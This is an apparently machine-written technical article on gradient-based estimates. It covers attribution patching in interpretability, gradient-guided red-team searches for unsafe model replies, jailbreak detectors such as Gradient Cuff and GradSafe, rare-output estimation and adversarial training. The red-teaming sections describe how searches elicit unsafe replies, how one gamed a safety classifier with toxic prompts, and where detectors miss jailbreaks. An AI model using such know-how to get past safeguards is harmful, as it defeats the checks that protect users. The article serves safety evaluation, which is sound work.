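A common test task is indirect object identification. A model given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". Researchers swap the names to make a second prompt with a different answer, and take the replacement activations from that prompt. They measure the effect of patching as the change in a score M, such as the log-probability of "Mary". The patched component may be a neuron or an attention head (one of several units that run in parallel in an attention layer).

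If a is the original activation and a + δ is the replacement, the true effect is M(a + δ) − M(a). Attribution patching estimates it as ∇M(a)·δ.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, counted 2.7 billion neuron activations in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on a 1,024-token prompt. Each activation would need its own exact patch. Attribution patching approximates the effects of all these patches with two forward passes and one backward pass.

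Let g(t) = M(a + tδ), where the activation moves from its original value to its replacement as t goes from 0 to 1. The true effect is g(1) − g(0), which equals the average slope along the path. Attribution patching uses only the starting slope, g′(0). If the curvature g″ is constant, the slope at t is g′(0) + t·g″(0), and its average is g′(0) + ½g″(0). The estimate is therefore off by ½g″(0), which is the ½δᵀHδ term mentioned earlier. If the curvature is not constant, its changes along the path add a further error. Zhang and Wang prove that this further error is at most L₃‖δ‖³/6, where L₃ limits how fast the curvature can change.

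### Correcting for curvature

Zhang and Wang correct the estimate by adding ½δᵀHδ. The full matrix H is too large to compute for a big component, but computing the product Hδ takes only one more backward pass, through the gradient calculation. In their timings, the corrected estimate took about three times as long as the plain one.

A single correction assumes the curvature stays the same for the whole step. For a step from a = 0.3 to a = 1 on the logistic curve from the mathematical analysis, with k = 10, the true change is 0.87 and the starting slope predicts 0.73, which is fairly close. Adding the curvature term raises the prediction to 2.69, because the curve bends upward at 0.3 but soon flattens out.

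Splitting the step into K smaller ones and recomputing the slope and curvature at the start of each shrinks the bound on the remainder by a factor of K². With five steps, the prediction in this example is 0.90.

Zhang and Wang tested both versions on models from five families, with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. They measured the average error on the five attention heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

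| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect objects | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, indirect objects | 14.80 | 5.69 | 2.94 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect objects | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect objects | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 |
| GPT-2, choosing a later year | 44.06 | 33.80 | 23.33 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 |
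| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.82 | 56.97 | 56.93 |

On Pythia-410M, one correction step more than doubled the error. Zhang and Wang attribute this to activation changes too large for a single quadratic estimate. With five steps, the error was 18.03%, only slightly lower than with no correction.

The correction also helped little on the facts task. The second prompt in that task replaced the third token with a random one, which may change activations more than changing a name does. A more natural test replaced "The Eiffel Tower is located in" with "The Colosseum is located in". In that test, one correction step reduced the typical error across heads by 54% in GPT-2 and 59% in Pythia-410M.

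Attribution patching is much more accurate for an average head than for the most important ones. The median error across all heads in Pythia-410M was 4.1% of the true effect, compared with 45.4% for the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. Attribution patching may also be inaccurate in work on refusal, because researchers usually look for refusal directions in the residual stream.

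### A warning score

Zhang and Wang also use the curvature term to flag estimates that need checking. Their reliability score is

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2|∇M(a)·δ|)

which is the size of the correction divided by the size of the original estimate. If R is close to 1, the correction could cancel the estimate or double it.

One GPT-2 head that detects repeated names ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. Its score was 1.32. A correction raised its rank to 12th.

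On a mixed set of heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, flagging every component with R above 0.3 identified 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. It flagged 40% of all components, and about two thirds of the flags were false alarms. This is acceptable if an exact patch follows, because the score takes little compute.

On a plateau, the score can flag a bad estimate that the correction fails to fix. For a step from a = 0 to a = 1 on the logistic curve with k = 40, R is about 20, which is a clear warning, but the corrected estimate is still almost zero, as shown earlier. A flagged component on a plateau therefore needs an exact patch.

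If the plateau is perfectly flat, as between two ReLU kinks, R is zero divided by zero. Zhang and Wang flag any component whose estimate is zero, but this also flags every component that really has no effect.

### Where the curvature comes from

Zhang and Wang conclude that most of the error comes from the network downstream of the patched component. The curvature of M with respect to a neuron's input was 2 to 66 times the curvature of the neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). A correction that used only the neuron's own curvature gave errors above 750%.

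This conclusion is hard to dispute for attention heads. A head's output goes straight into a matrix multiplication and an addition, so any curvature must arise later.

The case is weaker for neurons. Suppose a neuron turns its input z into the output f(z), and let m and c be the slope and curvature of M with respect to that output. By the chain rule, the curvature with respect to z is

m·f″(z) + c·f′(z)²

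The first term comes from the neuron and the second from the rest of the network. But the local correction Zhang and Wang describe, ½f″(z)δ², leaves out m, so it would do badly even if all the curvature came from the neuron.

Their other measurements suggest that much of the error arises in the neuron itself. In Pythia-410M, the median error was 35.2% when they took the gradient at the neuron's input and 4.3% when they took it at the output. Replacing a neuron's input affects the model in the same way as replacing the matching output, so most of that difference must come from the activation function. Kramár and colleagues take the gradient at the output for this reason, which requires no extra computation.

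### Kinks, jumps and narrow transitions

The error bound assumes that M has two continuous derivatives along the path, which is false at a kink or a jump. For ReLU(a − 0.5), the slope and curvature at a = 0 are both zero, so the estimate for a step to a = 1 is zero with or without the correction, while the true change is 0.5. The models in these tests have no expert routing, and most have no ReLU neurons. Sparse autoencoders often have kinks or jumps, and Zhang and Wang leave the resulting error to later work.

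A smooth but narrow transition satisfies the assumption only with a very large L₃, which makes the bound too loose to be useful. Such a transition can also be hard to detect. Zhang and Wang estimated L₃ from the curvature at the start, middle and end of each path, and the resulting bound held for 82% of cases in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma-2-2B. On a steep logistic curve centered at the midpoint, the curvature is almost zero at all three points, so this method would estimate L₃ as near zero.

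### Saturated attention and other suspects

Researchers had already traced some errors to particular parts of the transformer. Kramár and colleagues studied saturation in attention, where a softmax weight is so close to 0 or 1 that its slope is almost zero. If only one token's score s changes, its weight is a logistic function of s plus a constant. Taking that constant as zero, the weight at s = 10 is 0.99995 and the slope is 0.000045. Lowering s to −10 reduces the weight by almost 1, but multiplying the slope by the change in s gives a reduction of only 0.0009.

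Their remedy is to recompute the attention weights exactly after each replacement and use the gradient only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all the vectors that determine the attention scores takes less compute than two ordinary runs. In a test on Pythia-12B with the prompt "City: Barcelona, Country: Spain", it raised the ranking of many important components that attribution patching had ranked too low.

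Kramár and colleagues also found errors caused by cancellation. Suppose a neuron raises M by 5 directly and lowers it by 4 through later layers, for a true effect of 1. If the gradient overestimates the decrease by a quarter, the total estimate is zero. To reduce these errors, they block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates.

Normalization was another suspected cause of inaccurate gradient estimates, because dividing an activation by its length can make slopes vanish in some directions. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, removed normalization from GPT-2 Small with some further training, then compared attribution patching with exact patches on 480 indirect-object prompts. The estimates were no better than in a control model that kept normalization. The average improvement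 per layer was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082. This fits the finding that plateaus also remain without normalization.

Other methods change how the backward pass works. *RelP* (2025) replaces ordinary gradients with coefficients from relevance propagation, a technique that divides an output among the inputs that produced it. In tests on eight models, its results matched activation patching more closely than ordinary gradients did, especially for the residual stream and the outputs of MLP blocks.

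### Integrated gradients

A more general remedy for saturation is to measure the slope along the whole path. The method of integrated gradients estimates the effect as

δ · ∫₀¹ ∇M(a + tδ) dt

By the fundamental theorem of calculus, this integral exactly equals the true effect if M is smooth, or if the path crosses only isolated kinks. The integral misses the effect of a jump, because the slope is ordinary on both sides and no sample contains the jump itself.

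In practice, software replaces the integral with an average over a limited number of points. Take the logistic curve with k = 200, which rises from 10% to 90% over a distance of 0.022, and divide the path from 0 to 1 into ten equal steps. The midpoints are 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. The two closest to the transition are 0.45 and 0.55, where the slope is only 0.0091. The estimate is therefore

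(0.0091 + 0.0091) / 10 ≈ 0.002

The true change is 1. Every sample misses the transition, and using a few more can make the answer wrong in the other direction:

| Number of midpoint steps | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.002 |
| 11 | 4.55 |
| 20 | 0.13 |
| 35 | 1.47 |
| 50 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 0.998 |

With 11 steps, one midpoint falls exactly on the steepest part of the curve, where the slope is 50. The estimates stabilize only once the step length is about half the width of the transition. The multi-step curvature correction has the same problem on this curve. It gives almost zero with five steps and 5 with ten.

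Zhang and Wang's results for integrated gradients contain a possible sign of this. On GPT-2's indirect-object task, ten steps reduced the error to 3.30%, about as well as five curvature corrections using the same compute. But on Pythia-410M, ten steps left an error of 17.26% and 35 steps left 18.47%. If M changed gradually along the path, more steps should bring the error close to zero. Very narrow transitions could explain why they didn't, but so could a mismatch between the quantities that the gradients and the patches measured. Plotting M along the path would help distinguish these explanations.

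Integrated gradients are also impractical for a single component, because ten steps take ten forward and ten backward passes, whereas an exact patch takes one forward pass. The method saves compute only when all the components are changed together, since the same ten steps then divide the total change among every connection in the network. These shares include interactions, so they don't measure the effect of each component alone.

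Moving everything together still helps find circuits, the small sets of connections that carry out a task. *EAP-GP* (2025) compares three ways of scoring connections: one gradient, integrated gradients along a straight line, and integrated gradients along a path chosen to avoid saturated regions. On a task about countries and their capitals, circuits with 0.8% of the connections scored 44%, 75% and 83% respectively on reproducing the full model's behavior. With 3.2% of the connections, the scores were 87%, 92% and 94%. Saturation therefore lowered scores most for the smaller circuits.

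Checking whether the shares add up to the total change in M can catch a missed transition. Measuring the total change takes two ordinary runs. In the ten-step example, the shares would add up to 0.002 instead of 1.

### The gradient at the midpoint

If researchers can compute only one gradient, the midpoint of the path is often a better place to take it than the start. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, show that using the midpoint removes the ½δᵀHδ error. The two ends of the path are equally far from the midpoint in opposite directions, so the curvature term is the same at both ends and cancels when one end's value is subtracted from the other's. Only errors of third order and above remain.

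They also predicted that if a test set includes every pair of prompts in both directions, the midpoint estimate should have about half the error of the averaged starting-point estimates, with the opposite sign, because averaging the starting-point estimates then amounts to averaging the slopes at the two ends. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this in thirteen models at the last layer's output. The errors had opposite signs in 880 of 882 cases, and the median ratio of midpoint error to starting-point error was −0.52.

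This is the easiest place in the network for such a test, because only the final normalization and the conversion to logits come afterwards. The logistic curve shows what can happen when the response is steeper:

| k | True change | Slope at the start | Slope at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.245 | 0.235 | 0.250 |
| 10 | 0.987 | 0.066 | 2.5 |
| 200 | 1 | almost 0 | 50 |

For k = 1, the ratio of the errors is −0.51, close to the prediction. For k = 200, the midpoint estimate is 50 times too large, which is arguably worse than an estimate of zero. A large disagreement between the two slopes is a useful warning, but the slopes can also agree when both are inaccurate. For example, if the transition were at a = 0.3 instead of 0.5, both would be close to zero.

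### Spending some of the budget on exact patches

Another approach is to measure some errors directly and use them to correct the other estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, do this with 256 exact patches per layer. They patch a sample of neurons spread evenly across high and low estimates, and use the median error in that sample to correct the estimates for all the unmeasured neurons. They use the remaining patches on the neurons with the largest estimates.

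On Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with spending the same runtime only on the largest estimates. It works because many neurons' errors on a given prompt have the same sign. It doesn't require a smooth model, since the errors come from real interventions.

But this method can miss a neuron on a plateau. Its estimate is small, so it won't be among the largest, and a sample of 64 of the layer's 14,336 neurons would include it less than 0.5% of the time. Even if it were included, a few extreme errors have little effect on a median.

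Corrections learned on earlier prompts reduced the error in average effects by 75% to 79% for facts, but increased it by 52% for indirect objects in Qwen2.5-7B. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a biased choice of which heads to measure caused the increase.

### Explaining a refusal

Suppose an auditor wants to know which attention heads made a model refuse a request. The auditor takes a matched harmless request that the model answers, and uses attribution patching to estimate how much each head contributes to the refusal. If the refusal is on a plateau, the gradients are tiny and every head may look unimportant. Some heads may rank highest only because of small differences in an almost flat function.

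Underestimating a head's effect matters more for safety than overestimating it. Researchers can quickly identify a head that ranks too high by running an exact patch, but they are unlikely to check one near the bottom of a list of thousands.

Measuring log-odds instead of probability may help, as it did on the logistic curve. Starting from the answered request as well as the refused one may also help, because the transition may be closer to one end. Either step may still fail if the logits also have a plateau.

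Even exact patches can miss the cause if they replace one head at a time. Suppose ten heads each move the activation by 0.1 along the logistic curve with k = 40. Replacing any one of them changes the probability of the final behavior by about 0.0000001, while replacing all ten changes it by almost 1. The ten individual effects add up to only about a millionth of the combined effect. In log-odds, each head contributes 4 of the total 40, so the effects add up correctly in this example.

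Kramár and colleagues check for missed components by patching random groups of components and comparing the results for groups that include a given component with those for groups that don't. This check assumes that the components' effects roughly add up, so it could also fail near a sharp boundary unless the score is close to linear.

Directions found by optimization need a different check. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained directions to change the output as much as possible, and compared each direction's effect with the effect of replacing the entire activation at the same place. In six small models, the learned direction had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of 18,221 places. It can do this by leaving out the rest of the replacement, which would have pushed the output back. A refusal direction optimized in this way may therefore show what an intervention can force the model to do rather than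 how the model normally decides to refuse. Tanyel and Ayvaz discuss refusal but tested only base models, which have no chat training.

Most of the other tests also use benign tasks with short, predictable answers, such as names, years, capitals and verb forms. Accuracy on these may not carry over to other tasks. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares the two kinds of patching in π0.5, a model that controls robots from camera images and written instructions. Attribution patching's estimates had no significant correlation with the true effects (r = 0.089). It predicted that changes to direction words would have the largest positive effect of any type of change, but their true effect was negative.

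## Tests of gradient-guided search for harmful outputs

Attribution patching predicts the effect of replacing one activation. Red-teamers use almost the same calculation to predict the effect of replacing one token of a prompt, and they use these predictions to search for harmful outputs. A wrong estimate in attribution patching leads to a wrong explanation, while wrong estimates in a search may lead it to find nothing even though harmful outputs exist.

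### Estimating the effect of a token swap

A prompt of 30 tokens, for a model with a vocabulary of about 48,000, has roughly 1.4 million possible one-token swaps. Running the model on all of them would take far too long. If a token's embedding is e and a candidate replacement's is e′, the first-order estimate of the change in the score f is

∇f(e)·(e′ − e)

A single backward pass, followed by a multiplication by the embedding table, gives this estimate for all 1.4 million swaps.

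An ordinary gradient method can take a shorter step if the first one overshoots, but a token swap can't be shortened, because the points between the two embeddings don't correspond to any text. Suppose the score changes by 0.3t − 0.4t² as the embedding moves toward replacement A and by −0.05t + 0.6t² as it moves toward replacement B, where t goes from 0 to 1. The slopes at t = 0 predict a rise of 0.3 for A and a fall of 0.05 for B, but swapping in A lowers the score by 0.1 and swapping in B raises it by 0.55.

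Search methods therefore use the estimates only to make a shortlist, then run the model on each shortlisted prompt to measure its true score. This would show that A is a bad choice, but the search would still miss B because B never made the shortlist.

### How well the estimate ranks tokens

In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025) tested the estimate on a harmless task. They searched for prompts that strongly activate particular sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B, to help researchers see what each feature responds to. For 50 features, they tried new swaps in prompts saved from earlier searches and recorded which swaps raised the activation.

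Improvements came almost evenly from the whole shortlist, although the largest gains favored the top ranks. If the estimate ranked tokens well, most improvements would have come from the top. The shortlist contained less than 1% of the vocabulary, so this result mainly shows that a token's rank within the shortlist is a poor predictor of whether it will produce an improvement. When Cardoso and colleagues drew tokens at random from the whole vocabulary, better-ranked tokens produced more improvements.

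They also tried tokens to which Gemma assigned high probability at that point in the text. Some successful swaps had estimates near the very bottom of the ranking. Most of the tokens there were punctuation and formatting, whose effect the gradient seems to underestimate.

Searches from the same starting prompt often reached very different activations, because the method picks its candidates partly at random. The median gap between the best and worst of three runs was 0.20 of the feature's reference maximum, the highest activation found in a large body of text. The typical gap is probably smaller, because this figure comes from 50 late-layer features chosen to include many that were hard for the method.

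In a wider test on 486 features, gradient search beat beam search, which doesn't use gradients, on 56% of them. Beam search extends several prompts one token at a time and keeps those that score best. Gradient search did better in early layers, but beam search did slightly better in the last ones. A combination of the two beat gradient search alone on 70% of features and beam search alone on 84%, so each method seems to find prompts that the other misses.

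The arithmetic of a token swap is the same for a harm score, so every candidate still needs to be checked. The decline in later layers is also a bad sign, since a harm score depends on the whole network and usually on many output tokens. But the particular numbers may not carry over. A feature has one value at one position, and some features respond to a single token, which makes them hard targets. Harmful behavior can often arise in several ways, for example by suppressing refusal or diverting attention from the request, so a search has more ways to succeed.

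One search that finds no failure is weak evidence of safety. If each run has a 30% chance of finding an existing failure, ten independent runs will all miss it only about 3% of the time. But repeating the search may not help if the failure lies beyond a plateau where every run gets the same useless gradient.

### Searching with mixtures of tokens

Wichers and colleagues backpropagate a safety classifier's gradient to the prompt through weighted mixtures of tokens. The search can then adjust the weights slightly instead of swapping whole tokens.

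At the end, the method kept only the highest-weighted token at each position, which is another large change to the input. A mixture of 60% one token and 40% another may produce a harmful reply when neither token does so alone, so the final prompt needs testing as ordinary text.

In 2024, they tested 200 prompts from each method on a 2-billion-parameter version of LaMDA, an early Google chat model. The table shows the percentage of prompts that were distinct and led to a reply that each classifier called unsafe:

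| Source of the prompts | Classifier used in the search | Independent classifier, prompt and reply | Independent classifier, reply only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient search | 71 | 33 | 12 |
| Gradient search that favors natural text | 94 | 86 | 62 |
| Gradient search that hides the prompt from the classifier | 24 | 42 | 57 |
| Reinforcement learning from scores alone | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| People | 1 | 3 | 4 |

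Plain gradient search looks very successful in the first column but no better than reinforcement learning in the last. The gradient search had partly learned to write toxic prompts that made the classifier flag innocuous replies. Hiding the prompt from the classifier prevented this.

Favoring natural text also helped a lot, which Wichers and colleagues attribute to more varied prompts. But in Gemma, a strong penalty for unnatural text made the search worse, so whether favoring natural text helps depends on the task.

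They then repeated the test on a version of LaMDA with extra safety training. The success rate of the search that hid the prompt fell from 57% to 3%, and that of reinforcement learning fell to zero. Plain gradient search still got unsafe replies, judged without the prompt, from 20% of its prompts, even though the model would look almost completely safe on the other two results alone. Some of these unsafe replies used an antisemitic symbol that the classifier didn't recognize, and the researchers counted those replies by hand.

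The method needs access to the model's weights and a judge with a gradient. The original experiments also used prompts and replies only a few tokens long, so they reveal little about harm that develops over a long answer.

### Detectors that read the gradient

Some defenses use the gradient itself to detect jailbreaks. Gradient Cuff, a detector from 2024, samples several replies to a prompt to estimate how often the model refuses it, then perturbs the prompt's embeddings to estimate how quickly the refusal rate changes. It flags the prompt if the rate is high or changes quickly. This should catch a jailbreak that has only just crossed the refusal boundary.

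A sharper boundary makes the slope steeper but confines it to a narrower band. On the logistic curve used earlier, the slope exceeds 1 over a band 0.41 wide when k = 10, but only 0.18 wide when k = 40. An alarm based on slope would miss a jailbreak well beyond the band and flag a harmless prompt inside it.

Sampling also makes the slope hard to measure. If the refusal rate is near one half, the difference between two rates, each based on ten replies, has a standard error of 0.22. For points 0.02 apart, the slope then has a standard error of 11, which is larger than the steepest true slope on the k = 40 curve. Averaging over many perturbations reduces the error but takes more runs of the model.

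GradSafe, also from 2024, uses the gradient's direction to detect harmful prompts. It pairs each prompt with an agreeing reply and computes the gradient of that reply's loss, −log p, with respect to some of the model's weights. It flags the prompt if this gradient points in nearly the same direction as the gradients for a few known harmful prompts.

Taking the logarithm should help on a refusal plateau. On the logistic curve, the slope of −log p has size k(1 − p), which is close to its maximum when p, the probability of agreement, is very low. But if a jailbreak has already made agreement almost certain, the slope is close to zero, and the gradient's direction may then depend on small details that have little to do with harm.

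### Sampling when there is no slope

On a plateau, where the gradient is close to zero, a tester can still run the model and check its outputs. Beam search and reinforcement learning need only scores, though they also struggle if every score is the same. A missing gradient doesn't protect a model from attackers. The UK AI Security Institute reported in February 2026 that attackers can defeat safeguards that return only yes or no.

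Another option is to estimate how often a harmful reply occurs. If harmful replies occur once in 100,000, plain sampling takes about a million replies to find ten. Importance sampling takes fewer, because it draws replies from a modified model that gives harmful ones more often, then weights each reply to correct for the difference. If a harmful reply has probability 0.00001 in the original model and 0.01 in the modified one, each copy drawn from the modified model counts as 0.001 of a reply.

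*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* reports that this method matched estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The modified model is the original with its activations steered away from refusal. If it rarely produces a kind of harmful output that the original produces, most estimates will be too low.

The same paper used the method on 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 harmful queries. For one query to Llama 3.1 8B, the estimated probability of harm rose from about one in 8 million for the original wording to 28% for the worst paraphrase, an increase of about 15 in log-odds. The probability is therefore extremely flat near the original wording, but the log-odds may have changed steadily between the two wordings. Choosing the worst of 25 paraphrases exaggerates the typical effect, and 10,000 ordinary samples can't confirm a probability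 as low as one in 8 million.

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model. They start many replies, pause them at intervals and sort them into groups. If one of 1,000 equally weighted partial replies looks unusually likely to turn harmful, they might continue it 100 times and give each copy a hundredth of the original reply's weight. If 20 of those copies turn harmful, they add 0.0002 to the estimated probability. The estimate is correct on average however the replies are grouped, but good groups make it less noisy.

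Grouping partial replies by the model's activations at first and by harm score later worked better than grouping by harm score throughout, because the first few words of a reply are seldom harmful and their scores barely differ. The test used a 33-million-parameter story-writing model, and the target was a toxic story with a probability of about one in 80,000. Grouping by harm score alone was 0.38 times as efficient as plain sampling, while the best mixed method was 2.16 times as efficient. Even with that method, estimates from different runs varied by more than the probability itself.

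The mixed method also did better on Llama 3.1 8B, where the harmful replies were less rare:

| Type of request | Reference probability | Harm score only | Activations, then harm score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 1.77% | 2.23% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 2.06% | 3.19% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.40% | 0.31% |

So a model's activations can contain early signs of a harmful reply when the harm score doesn't.

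### Estimating outputs too rare to sample

The methods above start from a fixed prompt. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) asked how often a random prompt would make a chosen token the model's top prediction, a rare event. They used transformers with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of Python tokens.

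They found the true probabilities by running about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind, then kept tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could use about 65,000 inputs, too few for plain sampling to be of much use. Two of the methods use gradients:

- The token-score method uses average gradients to score each token at each position, then draws the tokens independently, favoring high scores.
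- The token-swap method changes one token at a time. Gradients suggest the swap, and the model's actual output helps determine whether to accept it.

Two of the methods search for inputs and correct for their biased choice, as importance sampling does. The other two don't search for inputs. One fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's logit and the highest logit. The other splits each final activation into two parts, treats the parts as independent and recombines them in every possible way.

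Suppose an output requires two independent conditions, each with a probability of one in 1,000. In 65,536 samples, each condition occurs about 66 times, but the two will probably never occur together. Recombining the samples gives about 66 × 66 successes among 4.3 billion combinations, or about one in a million, which is the correct probability.

Wu and Hilton scored each estimate q against the true probability p with the loss p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. The loss is zero for a perfect estimate, 6.7 for one that is ten times too low and 1.4 for one that is ten times too high. These were the average losses:

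| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Recombined activations | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Token scores | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Token swaps | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Token scores worked best in the smallest model but, unlike token swaps, got worse with each added layer. Wu and Hilton suggest that larger models are harder to approximate as linear functions and depend more on combinations of tokens. That would be a reason to check gradient estimates against the real model, although a four-layer model is still tiny.

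Even the best result for four layers is poor. Its loss of 1.48 is what a method would get if every estimate were about four times too low or eleven times too high. The researchers also adjusted each method's estimates before scoring, using known true probabilities that a real tester wouldn't have.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) retested three of these methods without that adjustment. Both gradient searches often found no examples of the rarest outputs and returned an estimate of exactly zero. Recombining activations avoided zeros but tended to give overestimates.

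Their own method treats a very rare event as a series of more likely ones, so a one in 100 million event might become eight successive one in ten events. The method keeps the final-layer activations that come closest to producing the target token, varies them and repeats with a stricter cutoff. Its gradient comes from a statistical model of ordinary activations, so it doesn't need a slope in the output. But the target token's logit must approach the highest logit gradually, a condition that is easier to meet in the final layer because little computation remains.

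When Parulekar and Liu penalized high and low estimates about equally, their method beat recombined activations in the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied in the two-layer model. When they penalized low estimates much more heavily, recombined activations did better. Safety testers may prefer the heavier penalty, since a low estimate can cause them to miss a real failure.

Methods that estimate the probability of a harmful output without searching for examples could be most useful where search is infeasible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, where any change to the input gives an unrelated output. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen hash, even with gradients, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. No one has shown that estimates of this kind work for harmful behavior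 in a large chat model.

### Forecasting the worst of many prompts

A company may test 1,000 prompts before release and then receive millions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the highest probability of an unwanted behavior across a larger set of prompts than the one tested. They measure the probability p of the behavior for each test prompt, then fit a line to the ten highest values, on a scale where log(−log p) falls linearly as the logarithm of the number of prompts rises.

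For example, suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a probability of one in a million, and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of one in 10,000. Then −log p has fallen from 13.8 to 9.2, or to ⅔ of its earlier value. If it falls by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in prompts, the forecast for the worst of 100,000 prompts is 1.7%.

Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models with requests about 19 dangerous substances. Forecasts for the worst prompt were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 were that close 86% of the time. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the prompts.

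Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence. A model can compute this in a single run, but the measure excludes every other harmful reply. In a smaller test that sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the forecasts correctly predicted when the highest probability would exceed one half in 75% of cases.

The method doesn't need a gradient, but it works only if the results from the tested prompts indicate that worse ones exist. If a rare type of prompt lies across a sharp boundary and no test prompt comes near that boundary, the ten highest values won't reflect the rare type. The forecast also assumes that future prompts will resemble the tested ones, but attackers adapt their prompts over time.

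Jones and colleagues point out that direct search can find failures so unlikely that no user would ever trigger them, and can miss common ones by searching in the wrong place. Testers can use search to find examples to fix and forecasting to estimate roughly how often failures will occur in ordinary use.

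## Experiments with adversarial training

Developers also search for failures during adversarial training, so that the model learns from each one. Much of the evidence on how adversarial training goes wrong comes from image classifiers, which can mislabel an image after small changes to it.

### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a single problem:

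min_θ E[ max_{δ ∈ S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the model's weights, x an input, y the correct output and S the set of changes an attacker may make. L is the loss, which is higher when the model does worse, and E is the average over training examples. The inner step searches S for the change δ that raises the loss most. The outer step then adjusts the weights to lower the loss at x + δ.

For images, S usually allows each pixel value to change by up to ε. A common choice is ε = 8/255, about 3% of the range from black to white.

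The inner search that needs the least compute is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes one gradient and moves every pixel value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps, recomputing the gradient each time and returning to S if a step leaves it. FGSM uses only the gradient's signs, so it can still raise the loss where the slope is tiny, as long as the signs are right.

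To test how well PGD solves the inner problem, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended in many different places but reached similar losses, with no outliers. Their network, trained with PGD on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, correctly labeled 87.3% of ordinary images and 45.8% of attacked ones.

Mądry and colleagues note that isolated, much worse points could still exist. If gradient ascent could reach a harmful region from only a billionth of the space around an image, 100,000 random starts would have about a 0.01% chance of finding it.

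### What the outer update needs

The outer update holds the change δ fixed and uses the gradient of the loss at that point. The usual justification is Danskin's theorem. *Architecture Selection via the Trade-off Between Accuracy and Robustness* (2019) presents a version that requires a compact set S (for vectors, one that is closed and bounded) and a gradient with respect to the weights θ that is continuous in both θ and δ. Under these conditions, the slope of the worst-case loss in any direction is the largest slope among all the changes that maximize the loss. If only one change maximizes the loss, the gradient at that change is the gradient of the worst-case loss.

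Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions do not hold in practice, because ReLU has kinks and the inner search finds only an approximate maximum. Adversarial training still lowered the loss steadily in their experiments.

A bad inner search can do real damage, though. Suppose δ is a single number between −1 and 1. The loss is 0.1δ to the right of a kink at δ = −0.2. To the left of the kink, the loss rises by 2 per unit as δ decreases, reaching 1.58 at δ = −1. Starting from zero, FGSM and PGD both follow the gradient right and end at δ = 1, where the loss is only 0.1. The outer update then trains against a nearly harmless change and may not fix the worst one. If the loss were flat around zero, the search wouldn't move. A random start would land on the correct side of this kink 40% of the time, but the odds can be far worse with thousands of dimensions.

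Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) argue in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* that even a perfect search for the worst input change can lead to a weight update that increases the worst-case loss. This can happen when several changes are equally bad. Suppose changes A and B have losses of 1 + u + v and 1 − 2u + v, where u and v are weights that are currently zero. Following the gradient for A lowers both weights to, say, −0.1. This reduces A's loss to 0.8 but increases B's to 1.1, so the worst-case loss rises from 1 to 1.1. Lowering only v would have reduced both losses.

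Latorre and colleagues therefore combine the gradients from several attacks. But they report that ordinary PGD training still works better for networks with ReLU and batch normalization, and that current theory can't explain why.

### Sudden failure with a one-step search

When the inner search for adversarial inputs is weak, training can lower the loss either by making the model robust or by reshaping the loss surface so that the search no longer finds harmful changes to the input. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2018) credits Tramèr and colleagues with showing that one-step adversarial training can converge to a model whose gradients produce only weak attacks.

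Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, found that this failure can happen very suddenly and named it catastrophic overfitting. They trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with ε = 8/255 and tested them with 50 steps of PGD from ten random starts:

| Inner search during training | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| One step from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
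| One step from a random start | 85.32% | 44.01% |
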